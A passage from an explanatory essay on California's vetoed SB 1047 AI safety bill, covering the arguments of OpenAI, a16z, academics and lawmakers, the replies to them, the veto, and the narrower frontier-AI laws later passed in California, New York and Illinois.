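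Some people thought the bill was too weak to be worth passing. Witold Wnuk argued that it would give companies a moral licence to go ahead and deal with the consequences later, and that its supporters would share the blame when models went wrong. The bill gave companies no legal excuse, because its duties added to those under other laws, and following a safety and security protocol (SSP) was only one factor in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It might still have given them a political excuse, since a company could have pointed to its audits and filings after a disaster. But without the bill, companies could point to voluntary safety plans instead, with no outside check on whether they had followed them.

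### What three states chose later

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois each passed a narrower law. The table compares these laws with SB 1047. It draws on the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The details of Illinois's SB 315 come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

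| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines on developers before harm | Only for imminent danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
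| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three laws let the state fine a large developer before any catastrophe. In California and New York, the developer must publish a safety framework, much like an SSP, and can be fined for failing to publish or follow it, making false statements or not reporting an incident. These provisions resemble the limited pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic proposed in 2024. But neither law includes what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, a rule making developers share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plan was defective. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no such rule either. Legislators therefore chose modest penalties before harm and left liability after harm to ordinary tort law, which is nearly the reverse of the deterrence approach.

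The fines are small for the developers they apply to, which have annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for each violation. Late amendments to SB 53 cut that maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither California nor New York requires the framework to meet a standard of reasonable care, so a developer that covers the required topics, describes a weak plan honestly and follows it has probably complied.

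Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That phrase is harsh on the final SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety and security protocols, though it fits the earlier drafts better. Anthropic also warned that without SB 53, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is an argument for enforcing safety plans before anything goes wrong. The company now wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules.

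New York went further than California in setting up a regulator. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the RAISE Act, make rules and charge developers fees. This office is similar to the kind of agency California removed from SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

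Only Illinois requires independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, so by 2026 a bill could require audits and still win broad support from both parties. The Illinois audits will start two years later than SB 1047's would have.

California adopted the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had requested in 2024. The company had argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract people still dealing with an incident. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. But California and New York both require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

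The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the California and New York laws, the developer has to report a theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

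## Why did OpenAI, a16z and some academics oppose the bill, and how were they answered?

Unlike most leading AI companies, Anthropic judged that the final bill was probably worth having. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon opposed SB 1047, as did venture capital investors, several prominent academics and nine Democrats in Congress. Many of these opponents wrote before the August amendments, and some of their best-known objections concerned provisions that the legislature then removed.

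### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August, two days after the amended text appeared. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing advanced models safely but argued that the federal government should set the rules.

Kwon opposed the bill mainly because chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and federal agencies already employ people who understand them. He thought the country would be less well protected if states competed for the same few experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but offered little evidence beyond similar warnings from members of Congress.

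Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, he objected to California being in charge, not to what developers would have to do.

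Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law. Max Tegmark asked Kwon to list the rules OpenAI would accept for itself if its competitors had to follow them too. The letter answers neither question. In it, OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress that would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed safety duties on developers. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that the company had said regulation was needed and was now opposing it.

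That summer OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, which would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content. Mowshowitz argued that this bill, like SB 1047, would in practice bind companies across the country, so supporting it was inconsistent with saying that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government. He suggested that OpenAI might have supported AB 3211 to head off SB 1047, because it expected the labelling rules to hurt its competitors more, or because it thought the bill was a good idea.

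The second motive depended partly on reports that OpenAI had an unreleased and very accurate watermark for text. But the amended AB 3211 no longer covered text, and one LessWrong reader thought academics could quickly build an open-source alternative anyway. OpenAI's position was also more consistent than Mowshowitz acknowledged, because Kwon's letter had listed deepfakes among the problems states could handle. The company's support for AB 3211 does show that it could accept some state regulation of AI.

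### The investors at a16z

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), one of its partners, wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Midha regarded models as neutral tools and thought the law should punish the people who misuse them. Midha compared holding developers liable for modified models to blaming a carmaker for an accident in a car that the driver had altered.

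Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm, and that they risked jail. The bill did not require such proof. The risk of jail came from having to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which applied to deliberate falsehoods, not honest mistakes.

In a longer letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) made seven main objections to the July draft. The firm said that start-ups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, and a company need not spend all the money it raises on computing for one model. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It had counted the computing used to train those models from scratch, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model.

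a16z's legal arguments were more substantial. The firm argued that the bill would burden interstate commerce far more than it benefited California, which could make it unconstitutional. It also noted that making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Mowshowitz replied that the bill mainly added transparency, and that a law which mostly repeated existing duties could hardly threaten the industry. The crimes a16z listed also mostly concern attackers, while SB 1047 dealt with the precautions of companies that might have equipped those attackers.

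### Academics and members of Congress

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the best-known academic objection, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), on 6 August. She argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, damage open-source software and cut universities off from the models they study. She called the bill's threshold arbitrary and complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes. Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

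Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, said he would "have a hard time knowing what exactly" he had to do to comply, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported. Ng thought unclear rules would favour companies that could pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the first to sign an *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill and called it "fraught with unintended consequences".

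Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the bill relied on safety tests and standards that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They wrote that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

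The Assembly committee amended the bill the same day. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, without the other six. They welcomed the "great improvements" and supported the new public reporting, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster, but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They thought controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons would protect people better than controlling models, which developers could release from another state. They said they had often defended California's laws, such as those on privacy and clean air, against federal interference, but the federal interest here was too great.

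The table lists the main objections that the August amendments overtook in whole or in part.

| Objection to the July draft | Raised by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Executives could face perjury charges over uncertain risk estimates | a16z | Perjury removed |
| The Frontier Model Division (FMD) had too much discretion | a16z | FMD abolished, some powers moved |
| Anyone who modified a covered model would be regulated | a16z | Only those spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning |
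| "Reasonable assurance" was undefined | a16z | Replaced by reasonable care |
| Developers would need a "kill switch" | a16z, Li, Lofgren | Kept, but only for copies the developer controls |
| A committee could write extra rules for open-source models | a16z | Committee removed |

### Dean Ball's burden of proof

Ball had read the amended text, and his argument did not depend on any of these provisions. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he imagined that in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, a similar law had made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He was sure that modern computing would be worse as a result.

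Ball then conceded that models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible, and that a rich company might release one anyway for business reasons. In that case, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms".

But Ball did not think that world had arrived, or that it was bound to. He believed policy should be based on known facts, not on anyone's guesses about a very uncertain technology, including his own. He considered a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, a kind of evidence but far from enough. He argued that software had flourished because developers could release it without permission and disclaim liability for what others did with it. Weakening those freedoms even slightly was, to him, a radical step, and regulators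 might go further later. Supporters therefore had to prove that the step was necessary, and he thought they had not.

In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz answered that people can only respond to exponential change too early or too late. He agreed that it was too early for detailed rules, but not for a law that mainly made companies reveal their safety plans. This is a good defence of the test records, audits and incident reports, which would have supplied some of the facts Ball wanted. It is a weaker defence of the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the ban would have restricted developers while the facts were still in dispute. But Ball's approach is safe only if clear evidence arrives before the first catastrophe.

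Ball also worried that developers would have to give classified information about weapons tests to California. The final text partly dealt with this by suspending a developer's duties where they conflicted with a federal contract.

### Replies to the main objections

The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was the hardest to settle. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill made the original developer responsible for "the whole chain of innovation". Mowshowitz replied that a developer would be liable for misuse of its model only if it had failed to take reasonable care and that failure had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, likewise told Li that her account of the bill did not match his understanding.

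Mowshowitz read the bill correctly, but the worry remains. Developers also had to consider modified copies of their models, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Once such a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, there might be no lawful way to release it openly. Mowshowitz accepted this, saying that if the bill hindered open models more than others, it would be because they were more dangerous. Lofgren thought the evidence pointed the other way, citing a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open models for now but recommended monitoring for risks.

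The final text supported Mowshowitz on the shutdown duty. It did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, which in effect gave open models an exemption. He also said that anyone who claimed open models could not comply was either misinformed or lying. That was unfair to people who had read the July draft, because, as a16z pointed out, its limit to copies "controlled by a developer" applied to modified versions but not to the covered model itself.

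Lofgren had also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off. But many start-ups already built products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw. Some critics also feared that hackers or a hostile government would trigger the switch. Mowshowitz agreed that this could happen, but thought it much less dangerous than having no way to turn an AI system off.

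Most start-ups and universities would have had no duties under the bill because their spending fell below its thresholds. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below them too, but feared that they would cross them if governments invested much more in university research. Universities and small companies could still have suffered indirectly if fewer powerful models had been openly available. Mowshowitz expected this effect to be small because most academic work did not use the most advanced models, though nothing in the bill guaranteed that it would be.

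He also expected audits to be cheap for the companies that needed them. A lightly traded prediction market gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model.

Lofgren and Eshoo worried that, with so few companies regulated, those companies could influence the regulator to protect their own position. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to say that the bill favoured big technology companies when Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Their opposition suggests that they did not expect to gain from the bill, though a company that opposes a law can still learn to use it against smaller competitors.

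Ng's complaint about vagueness still partly applied after the amendments, because he could not have known in advance which tests would count as reasonable care. But courts have long experience with that standard, and Mowshowitz saw no better alternative, since strict liability would be harsher and a government checklist would be rigid and easy to game. He also pointed out that the standard balances costs against benefits, which answers Ball's complaint that the bill ignored trade-offs between safety and performance.

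Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that a federal law would be better. He supported the state bill because he did not expect Congress to pass anything similar soon, and he noted that a later federal law could replace it. Wiener made the same argument, saying that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported.

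Wiener called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would cover anyone offering services to Californians, wherever they were based (Fortune, 2024). But a16z read the July draft as containing no such link to the state, which would have let developers avoid the bill by moving.

Mowshowitz also accused a16z and Meta of leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" against the bill. Some of a16z's claims were wrong, as its own letter shows, but that does not prove the firm meant to deceive. Its complaint about perjury was accurate at the time.

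### Speech and jailbreaks

One critic on LessWrong worried that officials could stretch the bill's phrase "other grave harms" to cover misinformation. The critic imagined Newsom seeing a misleading AI-generated image online and telling the Attorney General to shut down the model that made it. A defender of the bill offered to bet that the courts would reject such a case.

The critic instead offered to bet that, if the bill became law, the Board would issue guidance on "misinformation", "deceptive imagery" or similar topics unrelated to weapons or hacking. The defender called this a much weaker claim, because non-binding guidance is not a court judgment. The critic replied that the defender was not taking the bet. Both had a point. The critic had given up the original claim about the courts, but companies might well censor their models to match official guidance. The bill was vetoed, so the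 critic's predictions could not be tested.

Another reader worried that if no developer could prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, the bill might make it illegal to release any model good enough to write a serious computer virus. A second reader pointed out that the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The first was not much reassured, since ordinary people cannot write good viruses, and suggested also exempting anything a human expert could produce, at least for cyberattacks. The first reader thought companies with insecure software should fix it, perhaps with the help of AI.

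The bill would have barred the release of a model only if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the possibility of a jailbreak was not enough by itself. For a model that dangerous, the reader was probably right that the bill would have prevented release. Mowshowitz thought developers should hold such a model back, and that unpreventable jailbreaks were a reason to worry more about catastrophes. The reader expected the benefits of releasing it to outweigh some initial chaos.

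### Elon Musk and the polls

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August. He called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it, and said he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. Some opponents suspected that he wanted to hurt California after moving his other businesses away. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was still in the state, and Musk's long record of warning about AI is a simpler explanation.

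Both sides also claimed public support. Mowshowitz said that Californians favoured the bill by about 65% to 25%, a figure from an August poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. In its question, the institute described safety tests, and liability for developers who failed to take appropriate precautions against catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. It mentioned state bureaucrats, heavy fines for small start-ups and companies leaving California in its question. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because the bill would have covered few if any small start-ups. But neither poll shows what people thought before a campaigner described the bill to them.

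### The veto

Both houses passed SB 1047 by comfortable margins at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. He also warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

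Newsom accepted the opponents' arguments that the law should be based on how people use AI rather than the size of the model, and that it needed better evidence. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. His point about small models was also hard to reconcile with the complaints of a16z and Li, since a law that covered such models would have affected far more start-ups and universities.

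The governor asked Li and other experts to help design new safeguards. The working group he convened helped lead to SB 53, a narrower law enacted in 2025.

In 2025 some people on LessWrong argued that SB 1047 had done harm even though it was vetoed, by making politicians more hostile to AI regulation. California's record counts against this. The Senate passed its version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Newsom signed the law exactly a year after the veto. The argument is more plausible for Washington, where politicians were trying by late 2025 to block state AI laws altogether. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, urged Congress to keep such a ban out of the annual defence bill. But the industry would have had reasons to want a ban even without SB 1047.

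On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter in which an advocacy group asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts of the bill they had praised, such as whistleblower protection. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the kind of federal safety rules for frontier developers that OpenAI said it preferred.
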